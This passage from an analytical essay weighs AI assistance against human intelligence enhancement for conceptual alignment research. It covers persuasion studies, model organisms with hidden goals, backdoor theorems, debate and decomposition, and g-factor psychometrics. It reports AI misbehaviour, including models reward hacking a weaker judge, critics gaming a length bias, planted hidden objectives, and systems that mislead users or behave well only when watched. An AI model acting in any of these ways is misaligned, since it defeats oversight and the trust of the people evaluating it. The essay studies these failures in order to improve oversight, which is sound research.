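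The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners suspected their partner of lying or making things up. If people judging AI-written research were equally insensitive to accuracy, they would accept wrong arguments nearly as often as right ones. The signal J = t − w would then be close to zero, and an AI system would learn very little from their verdicts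 about being right.

Researchers who assess a safety argument are in a better position than these participants. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and covered issues on which people disagree partly because of their values. A researcher can spend days on an argument, look up its claims and ask a colleague to criticize it. AI's lead was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. That difference is modest, but the participants were all members of the public, so it is weak evidence about specialists.

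The effects also weakened over time. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the shift AI had caused had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does not show that waiting helps people tell good arguments from bad ones, because the human persuaders' effect faded too, and people may forget what convinced them.

The results also depended on the AI's goal. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed it to persuade, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to write a good paper. Those agents reported their negative results openly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to deceive the reviewers. An AI trained heavily to win reviewers' approval might behave differently.

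The shadow evaluations also relied on reviewers who had worked on the same questions for months, so they could see that an experiment was too small or that a conclusion went too far. Nobody has that experience with a conceptual question that only an AI system has studied, and reviewers who spent months acquiring it would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

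## Can conceptual alignment work be made easier to check?

Because people judge long arguments unreliably, some alignment researchers try to change what people have to judge. They can replace a question about future AI systems with an experiment on a small model, restate it as mathematics, or give the human judge an AI critic. They can also try to train AI systems to reason well on questions where no check exists.

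### Small models with known faults

Researchers can now give an AI system a hidden goal on purpose to test whether people could detect it. One team trains a small language model to pursue a goal without revealing it, and a second team tries to find out what the goal is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the second team's method. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study. Carlsmith mentions a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues that examined whether different auditing techniques could find hidden objectives in language models.

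The experiment does not show whether a planted fault resembles one that would arise on its own. A goal that people add in a short burst of extra training may be easier to find than one that forms over a whole training run, and a small model may lack the skill to hide it. Researchers can reduce this doubt by planting faults in several ways and in models of several sizes. If an audit gets worse as the models get larger, that suggests it would do worse still on larger systems. If it works at every size, researchers still have to argue that it would also work on a much more capable system.

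### From concepts to theorems

If researchers restate a concept as mathematics, they can settle part of a question about it by proof. Carlsmith's examples include attempts to formalise what an agent is, and a 2024 attempt by Christiano and colleagues to formalise when people can defend a model against backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase.

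To prove anything about backdoors, a mathematician has to decide what an attacker may change in the model, what the defender gets to see and how rare the trigger must be. Anyone with the training can then check the proof. But the theorem may be motivated by a worry about an AI system that behaves well until it could win a conflict with people. No attacker planted that behaviour, and its trigger is any situation the system recognises as a chance to win. A theorem about rare, planted triggers may not apply to such a system, and researchers still have to argue about whether it does.

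Suppose a project needs 60 days of derivations and 40 days of choosing and defending definitions. If AI makes the derivations 10 times as fast, the project takes 46 days instead of 100, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the derivations took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of conceptual work is still a large gain, but it is possible only for questions that somebody can formalise.

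### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one against a capable opponent, in which case the judge would only have to follow the exchange.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, one true and one false. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not improve.

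With two options, a judge with 57.6% accuracy accepts the right statement 57.6% of the time and the wrong one 42.4% of the time, so the training signal J is about 0.15. Before the debate, J was about −0.17, so by the earlier rule, training would have made a model worse. J started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Even after the debate, the judges' accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

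Combining the verdicts of several people, weighted by their confidence, did better, at 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question added nothing. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop may be due to chance. If the benefit depends on human judges, debate will use a lot of the human time that AI assistance is supposed to save.

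A judge also has to stay reliable when an AI system is trained against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker AI judge supplying the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the solution-only peak and that result.

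The gain in peak accuracy was small, but its persistence matters more for questions without known answers, where developers cannot tell when to stop training. But debate did not work without supervision. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They noticed the problem because many of the solutions the critic defeated were correct, which would be hard to notice on a philosophical question, where nobody knows what share of the answers should lose.

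*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three of the pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

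Where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Suppose a critic lowered the share of wrong answers that pass the poor check in the earlier example from 20% to 10%. At a 5% success rate, the share of passed answers that are right would rise from 19% to 32%. That is an improvement, but most of the answers that pass would still be wrong.

A judge can sometimes check an objection in philosophy too. For example, if a critic says that a premise contains a hidden moral claim, the judge can reread the premise. But finding out whether the critic is generally better than the judge requires a set of questions with known answers.

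### Breaking an argument into steps

Decomposition divides a judgement into smaller ones that people or weaker AI systems can make. Suppose an argument has five steps, and an AI proposes a good version of any given step 20% of the time. It gets all five steps right in 0.2^5 = 0.032% of its attempts, so a judge who could only assess whole arguments would have to read 3,125 on average to find a sound one. A judge who can assess each step separately needs five proposals per step on average, or 25 checks in total.

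The saving depends on accurate checks, because errors accumulate across steps. With the good check from the earlier example, which passes 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, a step that passes is right about 96% of the time, and if five steps pass, all five are right about 80% of the time. With the poor check, those figures fall to 53% and 4%. Decomposition also assumes that an argument is sound if each step is sound by itself, but an argument can fail because a word changes meaning between steps.

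Debate and decomposition can work together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has debaters collaborate instead of compete, reducing a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can close every gap in expertise. He thinks a large team of average online workers would struggle to assess new work in string theory, even if they could divide up the task and listen to AI systems debate it. But he adds that judging research at the level of the best human experts should be much easier than judging superhuman research.

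### Carlsmith's route from experiments to philosophy

Carlsmith claims that automating empirical alignment research would help a great deal with automating the conceptual kind. AI agents would first take over alignment research where experiments can correct mistakes. People would then have the agents run many experiments on methods of judging, such as debate, decomposition and new methods the agents propose. They would keep the methods that help uninformed judges correctly answer questions with known answers, then use those methods to judge conceptual work and to train AI systems to do it.

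The earlier steps need only subjects with known answers, and there are plenty of those. The last step needs evidence that a method that works in those subjects also works in philosophy. Testing this directly would require known answers in philosophy. Carlsmith recognises that these are harder to get and suggests several substitutes.

| Test of a judging method | Where the known answer comes from | What the test leaves open |
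|---|---|---|
| Find mistakes that someone planted in a philosophical argument | The person who planted them | Whether judges also find mistakes that nobody planted |
| Judge narrow philosophical points, such as the force of an objection | Agreement among experts | Whether the experts are right |
| Forecast events that the AI's training data left out | The events themselves | Whether the skill extends to unprecedented events |
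| Forecast the future of a simulated society | Running the simulation further | Whether real societies behave in the same way |

Planted mistakes are perhaps the most useful of these because they would let researchers estimate how often judges accept bad arguments. If judges accept 85 of 100 untouched arguments and 20 of 100 with a planted flaw, J is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. But people can only plant flaws they already understand. If natural flaws are subtler and judges accept 70% of arguments that contain them, the true J is only 0.15. The untouched arguments may also contain natural flaws, so the 85% is hard to interpret too.

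Carlsmith proposes two ways to judge research without ground truth. He argues that judges only have to recognise work as good as that of the best human researchers, which philosophers often agree about, and don't have to establish the truth about ethics or deception. This makes the task easier, though he acknowledges that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. He also proposes judging the AI system that produced the research. Developers could study how the system's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones that they can still check, and use the pattern to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't check. That last step is untested, and the prediction fails if the system behaves well only where it expects people to check.

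How much the last step matters depends on how much uncheckable work alignment needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher mostly through experiments, just as they could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves. He also points out that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through research they could check with experiments or mathematics. A commenter on his essay objects that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual progress. Experiments can yield very different figures for the same quantity, and someone then has to work out what each experiment measured. If so, empirical alignment research may contain more hard-to-check work than it seems to, but so may capabilities research. In a reply, Carlsmith grants that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than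 alignment research.

### Training AI to do philosophy

Developers could try to make AI systems better at philosophy instead of improving the judges. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes much of philosophy as working out how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. An AI system will often have to do this. For example, people have a rough idea of what counts as manipulation between humans, but a far more intelligent system would have to decide which of its many ways of influencing people also count, including some that people could not understand.

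Carlsmith separates the ability to do philosophy in a way people would endorse from the disposition to do it. The ability will probably come with general progress, since a system better than people at everything will also be better at this. But a system may understand how people would extend the idea of manipulation and still not act on that understanding. Carlsmith therefore expects disposition to be the main problem, though he notes that the timing of the ability also matters if people want help with alignment research early.

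Philosophy may be harder to train than other conceptual work. Forecasts can be checked against events, and developers can practise safety arguments on low-risk systems and observe the results. Ethical claims have no such test, and agreement among experts does not show that they are right. There may also be no single correct way to extend a moral concept. Training would then be less like teaching mathematics and more like bringing someone up in a culture, and developers would have to choose which culture.

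Carlsmith proposes postponing the hardest part. Developers would first build AI systems that don't go rogue and use them for tasks that don't require an exact match with human values, including most empirical alignment research and, more controversially, much conceptual research. Those systems would then help with the delicate philosophical questions. He worries that the problem of manipulation can't be postponed, because the systems that help with the research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

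The rated critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected show what a training signal for philosophy might look like. But the collection is small, and a model trained heavily on it could learn the main rater's tastes as easily as good judgement.

### If there were a number to improve

Some researchers think these methods put off the hard part. They argue that if a measurement reliably tracked alignment, even in systems far more capable than today's, developers could optimise for it as they do for benchmark scores, and the problem would be mostly solved. On this view, quick feedback is missing because researchers don't yet know what to measure, and working that out is the conceptual work they hoped to avoid.

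This argument is convincing for a single measurement that covers everything, but less so for partial ones. The automated researchers that reduced sycophancy and other failures made progress with scores that captured only part of each problem. A partial score becomes dangerous when people treat it as complete, because an AI system that optimises it can improve on what it measures while getting worse on everything else.

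### Help for capabilities research and the problem of trust

A method that improved conceptual reasoning in alignment would probably also improve it elsewhere, including in the hard-to-check parts of capabilities research. Asking models to reason step by step, for example, was once a simple prompting trick, and it proved useful across many kinds of task.

The earlier example can show both effects. Hard-to-check tasks made up 20% of capabilities research and 70% of conceptual alignment research, and AI made everything else 10 times as fast. Suppose that better philosophical reasoning doubles the speed of all the hard-to-check alignment work but of only half the hard-to-check capabilities work. As before, the alignment work would take 8 years without AI, and a dangerous system would be 10 years away.

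| | AI speeds up only checkable work | AI also reasons better about philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of capabilities research | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Speedup of conceptual alignment research | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Differential speedup D | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Years until the dangerous system | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Years until the alignment work is done | 5.8 | 3.0 |

Alignment still finishes too late, but by about nine months instead of three years. This also leaves half a year less for everything that depends on calendar time, such as negotiating a treaty or developing ways to verify one. People who expect safety to come mainly from a treaty could reasonably reject this trade, while people who expect the conceptual problem to decide the outcome would probably accept it. Supporters cannot easily deny this loss, because if they say that AI companies have neglected these skills and that progress on them would be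 easy, they should also expect companies to benefit from that progress.

Another objection is that the use of AI on conceptual alignment research may be limited by honesty rather than skill. People can hand over research they cannot check only to a system that is both good at it and honest about it. Today's models sometimes flatter or mislead users, and a more skilled model with those habits would be more dangerous to rely on. If the skill will come with general progress anyway, as Carlsmith expects, work on honesty would do more to make the research usable. This argument is weaker where people can inspect each step, because they can then judge an objection for themselves even if they don't trust the system that raised it.

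### AI as an extension of human thinking

In 2023, a group of alignment researchers proposed using language models to extend a researcher's thinking instead of replacing it, with a person involved at each step. They called the combination of person and model a "cyborg". They preferred models trained only to predict text, because these had no steady goals of their own. The researcher wrote an opening, the model produced several continuations, and the researcher chose one, edited it and asked for more. An interface called Loom displayed the growing text as a tree.

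The group's reasoning was partly about safety. Turning language models into independent research assistants means giving them planning and persistence, which would also make an AI agent dangerous. If a person supplies those abilities, the model can contribute its range of ideas without having them. The group accepted that its evidence was mostly anecdotal and that capabilities researchers could use the same tools. One early user, who had worked intensively with GPT-3 for about six months, said the model had given little direct help with alignment research because it was still too weak.

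Models have since become far stronger, but companies have developed them mainly as agents, partly for speed. If reading and choosing between continuations takes half of a researcher's time, even an instant model can at most double the researcher's pace.

There is little evidence on how well people and AI think together. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a debate and then discussed the question with two AI models. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. On alignment problems that have a good metric, AI agents did about as well without human ideas as with them.

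Human steering should matter more on tasks that have no score. In the shadow evaluations, for example, an experienced supervisor might have noticed the agents' mistakes within a day. A direct test would repeat those evaluations with a researcher who reads the early results and can tell the agents to redo work, and would count the hours the researcher spends.

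## Does higher intelligence raise ability in every field, including philosophy?

AI systems improve most at whatever developers can score, and the skill they gain carries over only partly to conversation and argument. By contrast, supporters of human intelligence enhancement expect that a treatment that makes someone better at mathematics by making them more intelligent should also make them better at philosophy. The main reason to expect this is a pattern that psychologists have found in mental tests for more than a century.

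### How psychologists derive g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. The same is true of intelligence tests. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better at completing visual patterns and at repeating a list of numbers backwards. Spearman proposed that all these tasks draw on one common factor, which he called general intelligence, or g.

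In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on a test has two parts:

score = λ × g + a part specific to that test

Scores and g are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and λ is the test's loading, which is how strongly the test depends on g. If two tests have only g in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates 0.56 with a pattern test and 0.48 with a memory test, and the pattern and memory tests correlate 0.42 with each other. The square of the vocabulary loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for patterns and 0.6 for memory.

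Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores on it that g accounts for. In the example, this is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for patterns and 36% for memory, or about half on average. In real batteries with a wide range of tests, g usually accounts for 40% to 50%. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as verbal or spatial skill, from skills that only one test needs, and from chance.

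People with high g therefore get above-average results almost everywhere, but their results are seldom as extreme as their g. Someone 3 standard deviations above average in g, roughly an IQ of 145, should score about 1.8 standard deviations above average on the memory test, and has about a 7% chance of scoring 3 or more above.

The correlations also leave open what g is. Spearman thought of it as a single mental resource. Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a large random sample of small, independent mental processes, because any two samples would overlap. On a more recent theory, abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when a better memory makes it easier to learn words. If Spearman was right, a treatment that raised g would help with every ability at once. If abilities grow together, improving one might improve the others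 in a child but do much less for them in an adult.

### Uneven abilities among very able people

Different mental abilities seem to correlate less strongly at the top of the intelligence range, where enhanced researchers would be. In *Correlations of Mental Tests with Each Other and with Cognitive Variables Are Highest for Low IQ Groups*, Detterman and Daniel (1989) divided test-takers into ability groups and found that scores on different tests correlated about twice as strongly in the least able group as in the most able. Researchers still dispute the size of this effect, partly because tests that are too easy for very able people compress their scores, which by itself weakens the correlations.

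If the effect is real, a gain in g would raise ability less than it otherwise would. Two tests with g loadings of 0.7 correlate at 0.49. Halving that correlation lowers the loadings to about 0.5, so a gain of one standard deviation in g would add half a standard deviation to each test instead of 0.7. This assumes that differences between people also predict what would happen to one person whose g went up, which nobody has been able to test at high levels of g.

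Very able people also differ in the kind of ability they have. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007) used data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children into middle age. The 2,409 participants were in the top 1% for ability and had taken the SAT, a university admission test, by the age of 13. The SAT is meant for people about four years older, so it distinguishes between children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

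Park and colleagues calculated two numbers for each child. Ability level was the sum of the maths and verbal scores, and tilt was the maths score minus the verbal score. A child with 600 in maths and 450 in verbal has a level of 1,050 and a tilt of +150, and a child with those scores reversed has the same level and a tilt of −150. More than 25 years later, participants with a higher level had accomplished more, but tilt better predicted the fields they had done it in. Those with a maths tilt were more likely to hold patents and science posts, while those with a verbal tilt were more likely to have published novels or to hold posts in the humanities.

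This is some evidence against treating high ability as interchangeable between fields, but it is weaker than it seems. A child who scores 700 in maths and 620 in verbal tilts towards maths, but still has a better verbal score than a child who scores 500 in maths and 600 in verbal. People tend to choose the work at which they are relatively best, so tilt may predict which field they enter better than it predicts how well they would do in other fields. Tilt could still matter a great deal for enhancement. A method that raised mathematical ability more than verbal ability would probably lead more people into technical work, including capabilities research, which would lower the differential speedup D.

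### What intelligence predicts in research

In the same cohort, people with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults than others with the same level of degree. This was true among those whose highest degree was a doctorate, and among those who had stopped at a bachelor's or a master's. The comparison is between people with the same level of degree because high scores at 13 help people get into good universities, which could itself explain a link between scores and later success.

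In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed an even more narrowly selected group into adulthood, the contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 1981 to 2000. At this yearly contest, the best secondary-school students from each country try to solve six problems for a maximum of 42 points. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations. Over ten points, that compounds to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations.

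Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above and just below the cut-off for a medal, whose scores were nearly the same, and found that the medal made no clear difference to later careers. This makes talent, or the training behind it, a likelier explanation for high scorers' later success than the confidence or place at a better university that a medal might bring. The study could not test directly whether a high score itself had these effects.

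Opportunity mattered about as much. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. On the figures above, we would expect a gap that large from a difference of 16 to 19 points at the Olympiad, close to half the scale. An enhanced child without good teachers, colleagues or funding could lose much of the gain from enhancement.

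Both studies measured success in fields where people can check results. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and mathematicians can verify a published proof. The evidence is therefore strongest for checkable work, which is also where AI is strongest.

### Why IQ seems to matter little among scientists

Some older studies found almost no connection between scientists' intelligence and their achievement. *Some Correlates of a Citation Measure of Productivity in Science* (Bayer and Folger, 1966) found a correlation close to zero between biochemists' IQ scores and the number of citations to their work. People often take such results to mean that intelligence stops mattering once somebody is bright enough to get a doctorate.

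Selection into the field offers another explanation. According to Agarwal and Gaule, physicists with doctorates reportedly have an average IQ near 140, a level that fewer than one person in 200 reaches. Scientists as a group therefore differ much less in IQ than the public does, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two things hardly varies. For a correlation r in the whole population, the correlation within the selected group is

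r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the spread of IQ in the group divided by its spread in the population. Suppose that IQ and research ability correlate 0.5 in the population, and that the standard deviation of IQ among scientists is 6 points instead of 15, so that u is 0.4. The correlation among scientists is then 0.2 / √0.79 ≈ 0.22.

In this calculation, each extra IQ point still adds as much research ability as before. The correlation falls only because the scientists' IQs vary less. The benefit of enhancement depends on the gain per point, so a weak correlation among working scientists is poor evidence that raising their intelligence would do little.

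Selection can also shrink the apparent gain per point. Suppose that half of all people have high ability and half have high drive, independently of each other, and that each trait adds 1 to a person's research output. In the whole population, people with high ability produce 1.5 on average and the others 0.5. Now suppose that a field admits only people with at least one of the two traits. Its high-ability members still produce 1.5 on average, but its low-ability members all have high drive, so they produce 1. The apparent advantage of high ability falls from 1 to 0.5, although ability adds as much to each person's output as before.

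These effects can hide a real benefit, but they do not prove that one exists. In the example, restricted range alone still leaves a correlation of 0.22, so a figure near zero also requires noisy measurement, a trade-off between ability and drive, or a true effect smaller than 0.5. The Olympiad data are the best evidence for a substantial effect, because they show a clear gradient among people at least as highly selected as biochemists.

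### The thin evidence on philosophy

Nothing comparable exists for philosophy. Applicants to graduate programmes in philosophy have some of the highest average scores of any field on the verbal and writing parts of the GRE, the usual American entrance test. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of more than 600,000 American students and found that philosophy majors did better than other majors on verbal and logical reasoning, even after adjusting for their scores when they entered university. These findings show that philosophy attracts people who reason well and may improve their reasoning, but not whether more intelligent philosophers are more often right about philosophy.

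The humanities posts that Park and colleagues could count can't substitute for a measure of philosophical ability, because other academics award them and they therefore measure how well a person impresses colleagues. Research on creative achievement also doesn't settle whether philosophy is more like the sciences or the arts. Reasoning ability and a taste for ideas are associated with achievement in the sciences, and responsiveness to feeling and beauty with achievement in the arts. Philosophy shares a faculty with literature, but a philosopher's daily work of finding hidden premises and counterexamples looks more like scientific work.

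The case for expecting a benefit is therefore indirect. Almost every mental task that psychologists have tested correlates positively with the others, and following a long argument, keeping several definitions apart and noticing an ambiguity are unlikely to be exceptions. Philosophical skill very likely loads positively on g, but it is unclear whether the loading is as large as it is for engineering.

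The following model uses invented inputs. Suppose that enhancement raises g by 3 standard deviations, that the skills used in capabilities research have a g-loading of 0.8, and that each standard deviation of skill makes a researcher 1.5 times as fast. Capabilities skills then rise by 2.4 standard deviations, and those researchers become 1.5^2.4 ≈ 2.6 times as fast. The table shows how the result depends on the g-loading of philosophical skill.

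| Loading of philosophical skill on g | Gain in philosophical skill (standard deviations) | Speedup of philosophical work | Differential speedup D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1 |

Enhancement gives a higher D than the 0.38 in the earlier AI assistance example, even if philosophy depends on g rather weakly. D reaches 1 only if philosophy depends on g as much as engineering does. The advantage over AI is also less secure than it looks in the table. If each standard deviation of skill doubled a researcher's speed, a loading of 0.3 would give a D of about 0.35, slightly below the AI figure.

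Dai thinks that the vast majority of people lack both the raw cognitive capacity and the reasonable philosophical tradition they would need to reflect well on their values. He compares the first to hardware and the second to software. Enhancement would directly supply only the capacity, which is another reason to doubt that it would raise ability in philosophy in particular. More able people might also develop a better tradition, as the first generations of physicists did without inheriting much physics, but physicists could use experiments to learn which parts of their tradition to discard. Whether people can do this without such feedback depends more on judgement than on ability.

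### Would enhancement raise g or only test scores?

The calculations so far assume that enhancement raises g itself, which a rise in IQ scores would not prove. The vocabulary, pattern and memory tests described earlier have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so if g rises by one standard deviation, scores rise by those amounts, an average gain of 0.7. A course that taught only vocabulary, and raised that one score by 2.1 standard deviations, would produce the same average gain. But only the rise in g would be likely to help with a philosophical problem that nobody had trained for.

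Each additional year of education seems to raise IQ scores by roughly one to five points, and the gains last into old age, but they may not be gains in general intelligence (g). Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, using data on 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. They compared models in which education raised g, and through it scores on all the tests, with models in which education affected particular tests directly. The best-fitting model was one in which education improved specific skills and had no effect on g.

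The study covers one group of people born in 1936 and is observational, so people who stayed longer at school may have differed in some other way. It still shows that scores can rise lastingly while g stays the same. Training in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, has had similar results. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications and found that people improved on tasks like those they had practised but showed no convincing gains in wider reasoning.

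Genetic methods are more likely to act on g, because they would change how the brain develops without teaching specific content. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits inferred from molecular data* (De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) compared people's DNA with their results on seven cognitive tests, using between about 11,000 and 332,000 people per test. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic differences in test results on average, with a range of 9% to 95% across individual tests. Some variants therefore act broadly, while others act mainly on one kind of task.

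The spread matters for embryo selection and gene editing. A polygenic score built from results on one narrow test would include many variants that help with little else. Building the score from the factor that different tests share would avoid this. Researchers have often used years of education instead, because they can collect it from millions of people, but it also reflects much besides intelligence. Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, attributed 57% of the genetic variation in educational attainment to influences not shared with cognitive performance. Some of these might be useful in a researcher, while others might only make a person comfortable in school.

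These results all describe variation that already exists among people. Some of the associations reflect the families people grew up in, and they shrink when researchers compare siblings, more for education than for test scores. Nobody has raised a person's g by changing their genes. Extending the results to the seven standard deviations Benson-Tilsen has in mind also assumes that the effects of many variants keep adding up in combinations that no living person has.

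### Traits that alignment needs and IQ tracks less well

Suppose that enhancement did raise g. Benson-Tilsen's own list of objections in *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the possibility that alignment research depends more than capabilities research does on traits with only a weak connection to IQ. He names these:

- wisdom, by which he means keeping track of many constraints and having good taste in what to attend to;
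- patience, persistence and attentiveness;
- humility, such as the willingness to find flaws in one's own ideas;
- sanity, which includes staying grounded when reality does not correct a mistake, and when the subject is frightening or strange;
- security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail or how an opponent could break it;
- urgency, such as dropping an interesting or lucrative line of work that does not help to solve the problem.

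He collected these objections to test his own view and warns that many of them, as he states them, don't match what he believes. This one still deserves to be taken seriously, because if raising IQ leaves the other traits unchanged, the gain for alignment is smaller than a comparison of IQ scores would suggest.

The limited evidence available suggests that the connection is weak. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) combined several hundred samples in *Personality and intelligence*. Of the five broad personality traits, openness to experience had the strongest correlation with general intelligence, at 0.20. Conscientiousness, the trait closest to persistence, had almost none. Even if intelligence caused all of the link with openness, a gain of 3 standard deviations in g would raise openness by only 0.6 standard deviations. No standard test exists for security mindset or for wisdom in Benson-Tilsen's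 sense, so there is no correlation to report.

Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly enough to include judgement, philosophical ability and taste, but he concedes that in practice it means whatever people can measure fairly easily, above all IQ, because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. Building a polygenic score requires testing a trait in hundreds of thousands of people, so the test has to be cheap. Enhancement is thus subject to a version of Wei's verifier's law. Genetic methods would improve the traits psychologists can measure, much as AI developers improve the abilities they can check in a model's answers. IQ is broader than any AI benchmark, though, because it predicts performance on many tasks that are not in the test.

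Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Similarly, people who became more capable without becoming wiser might pursue dangerous technology more effectively.

How much the missing traits would hold back alignment depends on how they combine with intelligence. If a researcher's output is intelligence multiplied by humility, doubling intelligence doubles the output at any level of humility, and alignment loses nothing relative to other fields. The gain is smaller if intelligence and the other traits govern separate parts of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half of a project deriving consequences and the other half noticing that an idea is hopeless and giving it up. Becoming 4 times as fast at the first half and no faster at the second would let the researcher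 finish the project only 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6 times as fast. In the shadow evaluations, the AI agents' weak point was also deciding when to drop an idea.

### Why have so few very intelligent people worked on AI risk?

A commenter under the post argued that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and said that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Ten years ago, one could have said that these people had never thought about AI, but that explanation is no longer plausible. If the commenter is right, enhancement would do little about humanity's lack of strategic competence and might add harder problems.

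Benson-Tilsen disputed the number, which assumes an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 for the whole world, although test makers set that scale using the richest and healthiest countries. With a global average of 90, the figure falls to about one million. The commenter tried several other assumptions and got figures in between. The argument does not depend on which figure is right, since even a million people would be plenty.

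A more serious weakness is that "almost none" is true of every group, so learning whether intelligence matters requires comparing rates between groups. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people in the world work on AI risk and that 200 of them are among 8 million people with an IQ above 145. Then 1 in 40,000 of the very intelligent would work on it, compared with roughly 1 in 4.5 million of everybody else. The very intelligent would be more than 100 times as likely to work on it, even though nearly all of them would do something else. Some of the very intelligent have also considered the question and concluded that the risk is small, so they have not neglected it.

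The commenter's point still holds in practice. If raising a child's IQ to 145 makes the chance of working on AI risk 1 in 40,000, a programme with 10,000 enhanced children would probably produce no one who works on it. Anyone who wants enhanced people to work on alignment needs something besides their intelligence to draw them to the field.

In his reply, Benson-Tilsen grouped strategic competence with several other rare abilities that humanity needs, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding very different people and organising large groups. He guesses that each requires high cognitive capacity together with high levels of other traits that nobody has yet identified. A higher IQ would help people with those traits achieve much more, but others would need a lot of extra intelligence to make up for lacking them, and could do so only if they had also absorbed good ideas from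 the people around them.

His guess implies a larger benefit than the commenter expected. Suppose a good conceptual researcher needs an IQ above 145, which about 1 person in 740 has, and must also be in the top 2% on some unrelated trait. Only about 1 person in 37,000 meets both requirements. Among 10,000 people whom enhancement had brought above 145, about 200 would meet both. Among 10,000 ordinary people, usually nobody would. The calculation depends on the trait being unrelated to IQ, which is the objection's own claim.

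It leaves open what the other 9,800 would do. Another commenter called very able but unwise people the strongest argument against enhancement. That commenter wanted a wisdom test alongside the IQ test, but doubted that anyone could collect enough data to build an enhancement method on it in time. Wisdom seems easier to teach than intelligence. Benson-Tilsen is interested in measuring wisdom, and he thinks that more intelligent people could use better ideas about how to be wise to increase it without any genetic method.

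## Can very intelligent people judge their own ideas without feedback?

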